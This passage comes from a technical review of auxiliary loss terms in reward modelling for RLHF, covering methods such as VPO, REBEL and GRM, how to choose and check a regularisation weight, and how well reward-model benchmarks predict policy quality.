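| RPO's win rate against DPO | 56% | 54% |

RPO did better on every measure, but mostly by small margins. The win rates come from 150 judged examples per model, so each has a standard error of about 4 points. The probability of the chosen responses also fell less during training with RPO than with DPO. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reduced over-optimisation, but the imitation term directly raises that probability, so the improved scores are better evidence of that.

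Cen and colleagues tested pessimistic VPO on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by comparing each correct answer with the incorrect ones. DPO's accuracy dropped sharply after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady. The drop resembles the overfitting that the term should prevent, although the test covers only questions with fixed answers.

The benefit of optimism is less clear. In simulated problems with 10 or 50 options, the optimistic version had slightly higher regret than plain maximum likelihood for the first 100 rounds and lower regret later, provided that α was well chosen. On a summarisation task, α = 0.1 beat α = 0.01 in comparisons with an online version of DPO, but its win rate fluctuated more during training. Cen and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model over three rounds, with another model labelling new responses between rounds. These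 are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Round | DPO | Optimistic VPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 22.2% |

VPO's lead disappeared after the first round, even though exploration should help in later rounds. On MT-Bench, VPO finished slightly ahead, scoring 7.61 to DPO's 7.46. The DPO figures come from another paper, so differences in training could explain gaps this small.

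All these experiments train a policy directly, with the reward implicit in its probabilities, so they don't show how a value term would affect a separate reward model.

### An earlier value term for robots

Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, had already added a value term to a separate reward model for simulated robots. Their training alternates between fitting a reward and improving a policy, and the policy then generates the behaviour that people compare next. They write this as a nested problem, in which the reward must fit the preferences and the policy must be optimal for that reward. Turning the second requirement into a penalty adds

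λ · (V(π) − V(π*))

to the quantity that training maximises. V(π) is the expected total reward of the current policy, and V(π*) is that of the best policy. The penalty disappears when the current policy is optimal. To simplify the computation, Chakraborty and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative and drop V(π). The remaining −λV(π*) doesn't disappear at the optimum. It penalises every reward under which a robot could do well, as pessimistic VPO does.

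The paper explains the term with the opposite sign, as favouring rewards that give the current policy a higher return, which would be optimistic. The printed training formula doesn't show which sign is intended, because it minimises the log-likelihood, which would fit the reverse of the human preferences. Anyone implementing the method has to choose a sign. Under VPO's theory, optimism would be the better choice because the robot keeps collecting data.

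REBEL also has no calibration policy, so V changes with the additive constant that the comparisons don't determine. Assuming that rewards are non-negative stops a penalty from lowering them without limit. With the optimistic sign, rewards would need an upper limit instead.

In simulated walking and running tasks, REBEL achieved higher true returns than both PEBBLE, a standard method for learning from preferences, and a version of PEBBLE with data augmentation. The labels came from the true reward, with deliberate mistakes added. The comparison used three runs per method. The uncertainty about the sign makes it hard to attribute the gain to either principle.

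### GRM keeps the language model's output layer

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, apply the imitation loss to a separate reward model. Engineers normally build a reward model by removing a language model's output layer, or language head, which predicts the next token. They replace it with a reward head that starts from random values. Early in training, the errors of this random head can damage useful features in the rest of the network. The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps both heads on the same hidden states and minimises

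(1 − α) · (preference loss) + α · (text-generation loss)

The derivation starts from the pessimistic objective, which is the preference loss plus γ · J*(r). Yang and colleagues split the preference loss into two parts with weights α and 1 − α, and express the first part through the optimal policy π_r, which turns it into the DPO loss. With the chosen responses as π_cal, the value term becomes the SFT loss. Under the derivation's assumptions, the objective still describes a single reward and its optimal policy.

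The practical method departs from the theory. Yang and colleagues let the weights on the DPO and SFT losses vary freely, and they replace π_r with the language head's policy, which need not be optimal for the reward head's scores. With the shared layers frozen, the text-generation loss would have no effect on those scores. GRM also drops the derivation's requirement that the average score under π_cal be zero. The theory therefore motivates GRM's extra loss, but that loss doesn't penalise rewards with a high optimal value. Yang and colleagues explain that a version with only a reward head would have to compute Z, which takes too much computation for a language model.

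This departure also changes how GRM can distort preferences. For given hidden states, the reward head still minimises the ordinary preference loss, so GRM has no built-in bias toward optimism or pessimism. Instead, it limits how far the shared features can move from those useful for generating text. The experiments measure which response scores higher, so they don't show whether GRM's preference probabilities are well calibrated.

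Yang and colleagues tried three text-generation losses. One is the DPO loss, and another is the same loss without a reference model, which saves memory. The third is a variant of the SFT loss:

−log σ(β log π(y⁺))

A complete response usually has a tiny probability, so this expression is almost equal to −β log π(y⁺). With β = 0.1, the default weight of α = 0.01 is therefore equivalent to a weight of about 0.001 on the ordinary SFT loss. This is consistent with the experiments Yang and colleagues ran with the ordinary loss, where 0.001 gave better results than 0.005 on five of six tests.

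### GRM on familiar and unfamiliar data

The main tests used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgments of MT-Bench responses served as unfamiliar data. Each cell gives accuracy after training on 400,000 comparisons, then on 40,000:

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
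|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1% / 68.8% | 73.4% / 70.3% | 71.2% / 69.1% |
| Label smoothing | 71.5% / 68.5% | 72.1% / 68.8% | 71.2% / 71.9% |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8% / 69.9% | 76.8% / 72.2% | 73.7% / 71.1% |
| GRM, DPO loss | 73.8% / 70.2% | 79.2% / 71.6% | 73.4% / 71.3% |
| GRM, DPO loss without reference | 73.9% / 71.4% | 79.7% / 76.6% | 73.0% / 72.1% |
| GRM, SFT loss | 73.2% / 71.5% | 79.8% / 78.7% | 73.4% / 73.0% |

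GRM improved accuracy everywhere, with larger gains on unfamiliar data. With plenty of data, the three losses did about equally well. With less data, the SFT loss was best, and it also takes the least compute. Accuracy on unfamiliar data was higher with α between 0 and 0.1 than at either endpoint.

GRM's default reward head has an extra layer that the other models lack, which could explain part of its advantage. Yang and colleagues removed this difference in a further test with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, for which α = 0.001 worked better. When trained on 400,000 comparisons, the SFT version of GRM averaged 79.5 on RewardBench, compared with 76.3 for the ordinary model. With 40,000 comparisons, the averages were 78.3 and 68.2. About six points of the gain with 40,000 comparisons came from the reasoning category, where results were erratic. The margin loss scored 43.6 in that category,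 the ordinary model 57.9, label smoothing 79.7 and GRM 82.5. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, GRM scored 87.0, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model trained on the same data.

To measure over-optimisation, Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models of the same size or smaller on 20,000 of its labels. They used each one to select the best of up to 405 responses per prompt. With the Mistral reward models, the judge's score rose by 1.5 for responses selected by GRM and by 0.5 for those selected by the ordinary model. When they trained policies without a KL penalty, the judge's score soon declined with the ordinary model but kept rising with GRM.

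They also flipped 25% of the training labels at random. With GRM, the judge's score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards, while most of the alternatives over-optimised more severely than before. Random flips are easier to resist than the consistent mistakes human annotators can make, and the researchers acknowledge that synthetic noise may not reflect real conditions.

### Why GRM might work

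Three further experiments help to separate the adversarial theory from the simpler explanation that GRM protects useful features.

With only 8,000 training comparisons, an ordinary reward model scored 65.1% on HHH-Alignment, a model with frozen pretrained layers scored 68.8%, and GRM scored 71.9%. Ordinary training therefore seems to have damaged features that matter for unfamiliar data, and GRM's extra loss seems to have prevented this.

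Yang and colleagues also replaced the chosen responses in the text-generation loss with general text from websites, research papers and books. With 400,000 comparisons, this version scored 79.2% on HHH-Alignment, almost the same as GRM's 79.8%. With 40,000, it scored 74.5%, compared with 70.3% for the ordinary model and 78.7% for GRM. The adversarial theory gives no reason to expect a benefit from general text, which contains no information about which responses to be cautious about. Protecting the features therefore seems to account for most of GRM's gain with the larger dataset and about half with the smaller one. The rest could come from pessimism, or just from training on text that resembles the test responses.

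The third experiment used a term closer to the theory. This term acts directly on the reward head and raises the scores of chosen responses. Some results were slightly better than the ordinary model's and others slightly worse. But this version leaves out Z, the part of the value that penalises high scores on other outputs, so the experiment is not a fair test of pessimism.

A later comparison was much less favourable to GRM. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), which proposes a rival method, varied the weight on the text-generation loss and found that GRM's RewardBench score fluctuated between about 45 and 65, always below that of an ordinary reward model. The paper suggests that predicting text conflicts with learning a reward. Some poor results were to be expected, because the weight ratios went as high as 10 and Yang and colleagues had already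 found 0.1 too large. But an excessive weight can't explain why GRM also trailed at the lower ratios. Because the two papers' results conflict, it is uncertain how well GRM transfers to other training set-ups.

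## Choosing the weight and checking what it changed

GRM worked best with a weight of 0.01 on one language model and 0.001 on another. Such differences are normal because the weight scales the auxiliary term relative to the main loss, and the size of each depends on the code and the data.

### Why a weight seldom transfers

Suppose 90% of people prefer the first of two outputs, and the code adds a ridge penalty of (λ/2)Δ² once for the pair. One version of the code sums the preference loss over the labels and sets λ = 1. Another averages the loss and sets λ = 0.1. These are the fitted probabilities for the first output:

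| Labels for the pair | Summed loss, λ = 1 | Averaged loss, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 78% |
| 100 | 88% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 78% |

With ten labels the two versions are identical. With ten times as many, the summed loss is ten times as large but the penalty is unchanged, so the penalty's relative weight falls to a tenth. The averaged loss doesn't grow, so the bias of 12 points remains however many labels people provide. If an engineer tunes the weight on a tenth of the data and wants the penalty to act as the same prior on the full set, the weight should stay the same for the summed loss and be divided by ten for the averaged loss.

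The right weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If the code divides the score gap by 10 before applying the logistic function, the scores must be ten times as large to give the same probabilities. A squared penalty on them is then 100 times as large, so a weight of 0.0001 has the same effect as 0.01 would without the division. ODIN's length term needs no such adjustment because it uses a correlation, which doesn't change with scale.

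The number of outputs per prompt can change a term's effect. Pairwise centring doesn't necessarily shrink the gaps when there are two outputs, but with nine it acts like a ridge penalty with about 1.6 times the nominal weight.

Batch size affects any term computed over a whole batch. In batch-wise centring (BSR), the part that acts on individual pairs is proportional to 1/B, so going from 128 pairs per batch to 8 makes it 16 times stronger. Smaller batches also make correlation terms noisier. Scores unrelated to length have, by chance, an average absolute correlation with it of about 0.07 in batches of 128 responses and 0.31 in batches of 8. In small batches, the correlation term therefore penalises the network for a dependence that doesn't exist.

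### Ways to set the weight

Engineers usually choose the weight by cross-validation. For each candidate weight, they split the comparisons into parts, for example ten, train on nine, measure the preference loss on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. They choose the weight with the lowest average loss. All comparisons for one prompt should go into the same part, since otherwise the model can do well by remembering outputs it has seen.

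Changing the weight often changes the held-out loss only slightly. In the 90% example, an averaged weight of 0.01 raises the loss from 0.325 to 0.327, and confirming that difference at two standard errors would take nearly 4,000 held-out labels. A more serious problem is that held-out comparisons resemble the training data, while the policy's outputs may not. BSR's gains, for example, came on unfamiliar comparisons, so a test on familiar ones would have given little reason to use it.

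In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used a quicker rule, adjusting the weight of an L2 penalty to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They trained an ensemble of reward models on comparisons of short video clips and held out a fraction 1/e of the data (about 37%) for each model. A ratio above 1.5 suggests overfitting, so the weight should be increased, while a ratio below 1.1 suggests that the penalty is too strong.

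This suited their set-up because new comparisons kept arriving during training. They write the preference loss as a sum, so a fixed weight would have had less effect as the data grew. But the rule doesn't minimize validation loss. For example, a training loss of 0.50 and a validation loss of 0.60 give an acceptable ratio of 1.2. If those losses were 0.30 and 0.56 instead, the ratio would be 1.87 and the rule would increase the weight, even though the model would be better at predicting new choices.

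The ratio also becomes unstable as the training loss approaches zero. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps every predicted probability at 95%, so the loss on a clear preference can't fall below 0.05.

Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the data. For a ridge penalty, it chooses the prior variance v that makes the observed labels most probable, averaged over the reward gaps the prior allows, and sets λ = 1/v on the summed loss. Repeated labels on the same pairs can determine v, because people agree more often when the gap is larger. If the pairs are unrelated and each has only one label, v can't be estimated, because a prior centred on zero gives either choice a 50% chance whatever its variance.

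A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of about 2.3, or λ ≈ 0.18, reproduces the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers. The earlier estimate of 0.39 assumed that every pair was equally contentious. With λ = 0.39, a Gaussian prior includes so many near ties that agreement would be only 66%. For a neural network, engineers would have to approximate the average, for instance with the evidence lower bound.

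A schedule changes the weight during training. ICRM divides it by the number of demonstrations, PBRR lowers it with each round of data, and VPL cycles it between 0 and 1 in the robot tasks. A large early weight can keep the network from fitting accidental details before it has seen much data. But if the weight falls to zero, the size of the gaps again depends on when training stops. A schedule also requires choosing at least two numbers instead of one, the starting value and the rate of change.

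The last method is to choose a target level c for the term and let the weight follow. After each step, the code updates

λ ← max(0, λ + s · (A − c))

where A is the current value of the term and s is a small step size. If the target for the mean squared gap is 4 and the current value is 6, then s = 0.01 raises λ by 0.02. Once the value drops below 4, λ falls again. The target is easier to transfer than a weight, because λ adjusts itself to a summed or averaged loss. It still depends on the scale of the scores, and someone has to decide that 4 is a sensible value. Without convexity, the weight may also swing back and forth without settling, since there may be no λ whose solution meets the target.

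### How two losses conflict

Take again the pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, where the person chose the first output. A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each score rises:

- preference loss: (−0.31, 0.31)
- centring penalty, (r₁ + r₂)²: (3.2, 3.2)
- ridge penalty, ½(r₁² + r₂²): (1.2, 0.4)

Two losses conflict when the dot product of their gradients is negative, because a small gradient descent step on one raises the other. For the preference loss and the centring penalty, the dot product is −0.31 × 3.2 + 0.31 × 3.2 = 0, so they don't conflict. For the preference loss and the ridge penalty, it is −0.31 × 1.2 + 0.31 × 0.4 ≈ −0.25, so they do.

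A small step down the combined gradient lowers the preference loss in proportion to 0.192 − 0.248λ, where λ is the weight and 0.192 is the squared length of the preference gradient. When λ is above about 0.78, the step worsens the fit to this choice.

In a network the scores share parameters, which can create conflicts that don't appear in the formulas. Suppose a centring step lowers the first output's score by 0.2 but the second's by only 0.1. The gap between them then shrinks from 0.8 to 0.7. A similar effect may explain how BSR changed the gaps between scores.

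Engineers can measure the conflict between the auxiliary term and the preference loss by computing the gradient of each on the same batch and taking the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine near −1 late in training doesn't indicate failure, because the two gradients must cancel at a minimum of the combined loss. The cosine is more useful early in training, when it can show that the auxiliary term already works against the preference data before the model has learned much from it.

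### Reading a sweep as a trade-off curve

A sweep trains the same model at several weights. Plotting the preference loss against the value of the term gives a trade-off curve. For the 90% pair with an averaged loss, the points are:

| λ | Squared gap | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.83 | 0.325 |
| 0.01 | 3.97 | 0.327 |
| 0.1 | 1.54 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.578 |

The first step removes 18% of the squared gap while barely raising the preference loss, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Each later step raises the loss far more. A reasonable choice is the largest weight before the loss starts to climb steeply, unless the purpose of the term justifies a greater increase.

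A larger weight can never improve the best attainable fit to the training data. As the weight increases, the loss on held-out data may fall at first, because the term removes overfitting, and then rise. In the BaseReward ablation, larger weights on the centring term generally gave worse results, so the sweep did not support using it. A sweep is too narrow to locate the optimum if the best result is at the end of the range, as it was for InfoRM on harmlessness prompts, where the largest setting did best.

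An overall curve can also hide opposite changes, such as BSR's gain on RM-Bench's hard pairs and its loss on the easy ones. Engineers therefore need a separate curve for each group of comparisons they care about.

### Held-out likelihood and accuracy

To compare the checks, suppose that half of all pairs split people 60% to 40% and the other half split them 90% to 10%. The table gives the results on a very large test set. The calibration error, which the next part defines, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the shares who chose each output:

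| Fitted preferences | Held-out loss | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90%, as people choose | 0.499 | 0 | 75% |
| Every gap halved | 0.538 | 0.100 | 75% |
| Ridge penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Ridge penalty, then gaps × 1.72 | 0.500 | 0.013 | 75% |
| Margin of 1 | 0.520 | 0.066 | 75% |
| 75% on every pair | 0.562 | 0 | 75% |
| 50% on every pair | 0.693 | 0 | 50% |

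Pairwise accuracy is the same in the first six rows. It depends only on which output scores higher, so it can't detect shrinkage, inflated confidence or a complete loss of the difference between close and clear preferences. Even a perfect model would reach only 75% accuracy on individual labels here, because people disagree with one another.

The held-out loss detects every distortion in the table but doesn't identify the cause. Engineers can narrow it down by refitting the scale. They multiply all the gaps by the constant that gives the lowest loss on one half of the held-out data, then measure the loss on the other half. For the ridge penalty, this removes nearly all the increase in loss, so most of the distortion was uniform shrinkage, which tuning β in policy training would also correct. Rescaling can't repair the model that predicts 75% on every pair.

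*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses the same idea to compare two theories of how people judge behaviour. It fits a scaling factor for each theory with ten-fold cross-validation on 1,812 human preferences. The loss was 0.62 for the theory that people compare total reward and 0.57 for the theory that they compare regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69. Because the scale was fitted separately for each theory, scale alone can't explain the difference.

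Breaking accuracy down by strength of agreement requires several labels per pair. In the example, a model that ranks every pair correctly agrees with 60% of labels on the close pairs and 90% on the clear ones. If a term reversed all the close preferences, agreement on the close pairs would drop to 40% and agreement on the clear ones would stay at 90%. Accuracy by topic, language or type of user can similarly reveal damage to a small group, but only for groups that engineers have thought to label. The results are also noisy, since with 100 pairs and 80% accuracy the standard error is 4 points.

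### Calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins, usually ten, and compares the average prediction in each bin with what people chose:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |p_b − w_b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, N is the total number of pairs, p_b is the average predicted probability that people choose a given output, and w_b is the share of pairs in the bin in which they chose it. For the ridge penalty in the table, half the predictions average 57.1% where people choose the output 60% of the time, and the other half average 77.6% where people choose it 90% of the time. The error is 0.5 × 0.029 + 0.5 × 0.124 ≈ 0.076.

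Checking calibration doesn't require repeated labels for any one pair, but the order of the outputs matters. Preference files often list the chosen output first, and then the observed share of pairs in which the first output was preferred is 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by including each pair in both orders with opposite labels. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the preferred item always comes second, so the calibration plots cover only half the range of probabilities.

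A useless model can also have a low calibration error. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that binned errors fall to zero if a model always predicts the average, as the last two rows of the table illustrate. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice (1 or 0), distinguishes these two models. It is 0.165 for the ideal model and 0.188 for the one that predicts 75% everywhere. Errors within a bin can also cancel. If a model predicts 75% for two equally large groups of users whose true shares are 95% and 55%, its calibration error is zero.

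The formula takes the absolute value of the error, so the ridge penalty, which lowers confidence, looks similar to the margin, which raises it. Small test sets also bias the error upward. With 1,000 pairs spread evenly over ten bins between 50% and 100%, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of about 0.03.

Published measurements use the word "calibration" for several different things. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces OPRM, a reward model that predicts a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The paper groups the ratings into bad, normal and good, and compares the predicted groups with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified on RewardBench:

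| Model | Calibration error on quality groups | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 26.7% | – |
| OPRM | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| OPRM trained with quality labels | 5.2% | 88.9% |

Training with quality labels halved the calibration error but lowered pairwise accuracy on the same benchmark, so the two checks would select different models. The lower error is expected, because that version trained on the kind of labels the test uses. The result concerns the quality of single responses, so it doesn't show whether people choose a response 80% of the time when the model predicts an 80% preference for it. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends the binned error to rankings of several outputs.

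In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a score calibrated if it equals the share of the reference model's responses that the scored response beats. They scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points were far from the straight line that calibration requires, and the distance varied by prompt. This result isn't evidence that the predicted preferences were wrong, and it is unsurprising because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require scores to match ranks.

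Their remedy affects the choice of weight, though. They replace each score with its estimated rank before training the policy, which removes the constant C(x) and any shrinkage, even or uneven, that preserves the order. With 100 samples per prompt, the estimated rank is within 0.14 of the true rank with 95% probability. At a given KL divergence, the resulting policies had better win rates than several alternatives on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same on summaries. An auxiliary term can then affect the policy only by changing the order of the scores, so the calibration of the original scores no longer matters.

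### The distribution of score gaps

Plotting each pair's gap with the term against its gap without it shows how the term changed the gaps. Uniform shrinkage gives a straight line through zero, a ridge penalty bends the line at large gaps, and a margin may split the points into two clusters. The plot doesn't show which gaps are right, so engineers still need the held-out choices.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, directly tests the gaps between scores. Its 102 "ties" prompts each have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A reward model does well if every correct answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant affects neither condition, so the test detects uneven changes in the gaps but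 not uniform rescaling.

In reinforcement learning, the reward gaps that matter most are between outputs the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different data and made a sixth by compressing the gaps in the true reward while preserving its ranking. The sixth was therefore 100% accurate, but after they put all the models on a common scale, its scores had a variance of only 0.11 on the policy's outputs. The trained models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of those outputs.

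The true reward rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model, and over longer training the trained models' errors can lead to reward hacking. Still, a term can slow training if it shrinks the score gaps between likely outputs while leaving other gaps wide. Neither measuring accuracy nor normalising the scores would reveal or fix this problem.

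### Do benchmark scores predict the policy?

The most direct check is to train policies at several weights and compare their outputs. This takes a lot of compute, and a judge that shares the reward model's biases will miss those biases in the outputs. If β stays fixed, the comparison also confounds the term's effect with a change in policy temperature, so β needs tuning for each weight. Most teams prefer to rely on a benchmark, which works better or worse depending on how they use the scores.

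Accuracy is a good measure for best-of-N selection, which uses only the ranking. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per prompt and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and performance on seven tasks.

They then trained 17 policies with PPO. Reward models with low scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Policies performed much worse when the reward model came from a different model family, even if it scored near the top. Other benchmarks followed the same pattern.

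An earlier study by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found more support for accuracy. They trained a policy with DPO on labels from each of nine reward models, then collected 12,190 human votes comparing the results. Accuracy on human preferences predicted those votes better than the other measures tested, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. A reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories, such as mathematics or hard prompts, predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This supports checking subgroups, because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one of them. But with only nine models, a 95% interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96.

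More recent work finds that benchmarks differ widely in how well they predict policy quality. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with GRPO against 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the study's own benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its benchmark predicts best-of-N and PPO results better than others do. Researchers have good reason to test a new benchmark on tasks like those it covers, so these results may not carry over to other tasks.

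*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write an assessment before choosing a response. Two of them had nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%) and on two other benchmarks, but a judge model found unsound reasons behind 40% of the first model's correct choices on HelpSteer3 and 59% of the second's. The policy trained with the first model kept improving, while the policy trained with the second collapsed even as its reward rose.

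Across a handful of reward models, accuracy correlated with policy quality at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when only correct choices with sound reasons were counted. The models' accuracies on HelpSteer3 were all between about 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. An ordinary reward model outputs no reasons to inspect, so the nearest equivalent is to check its scores on counterfactual pairs.

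None of these studies varied the weight of an auxiliary term, so they are only indirectly relevant to choosing one. A sweep over weights keeps the base model and data fixed, which removes the problem of mismatched families. But accuracy often varies by only a point or two across the sweep, well within the range where Malik and colleagues found no difference between policies. Benchmark accuracy can therefore rule out a seriously harmful weight, but it is a poor basis for choosing among the rest.

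For best-of-N selection, engineers should choose the weight whose reward model best ranks the reference model's own outputs. For reinforcement learning, they can narrow the choice to two or three weights using the held-out loss after rescaling, the results for the weakest subgroup and the reward variance on the policy's outputs, then do a short policy training run with each.
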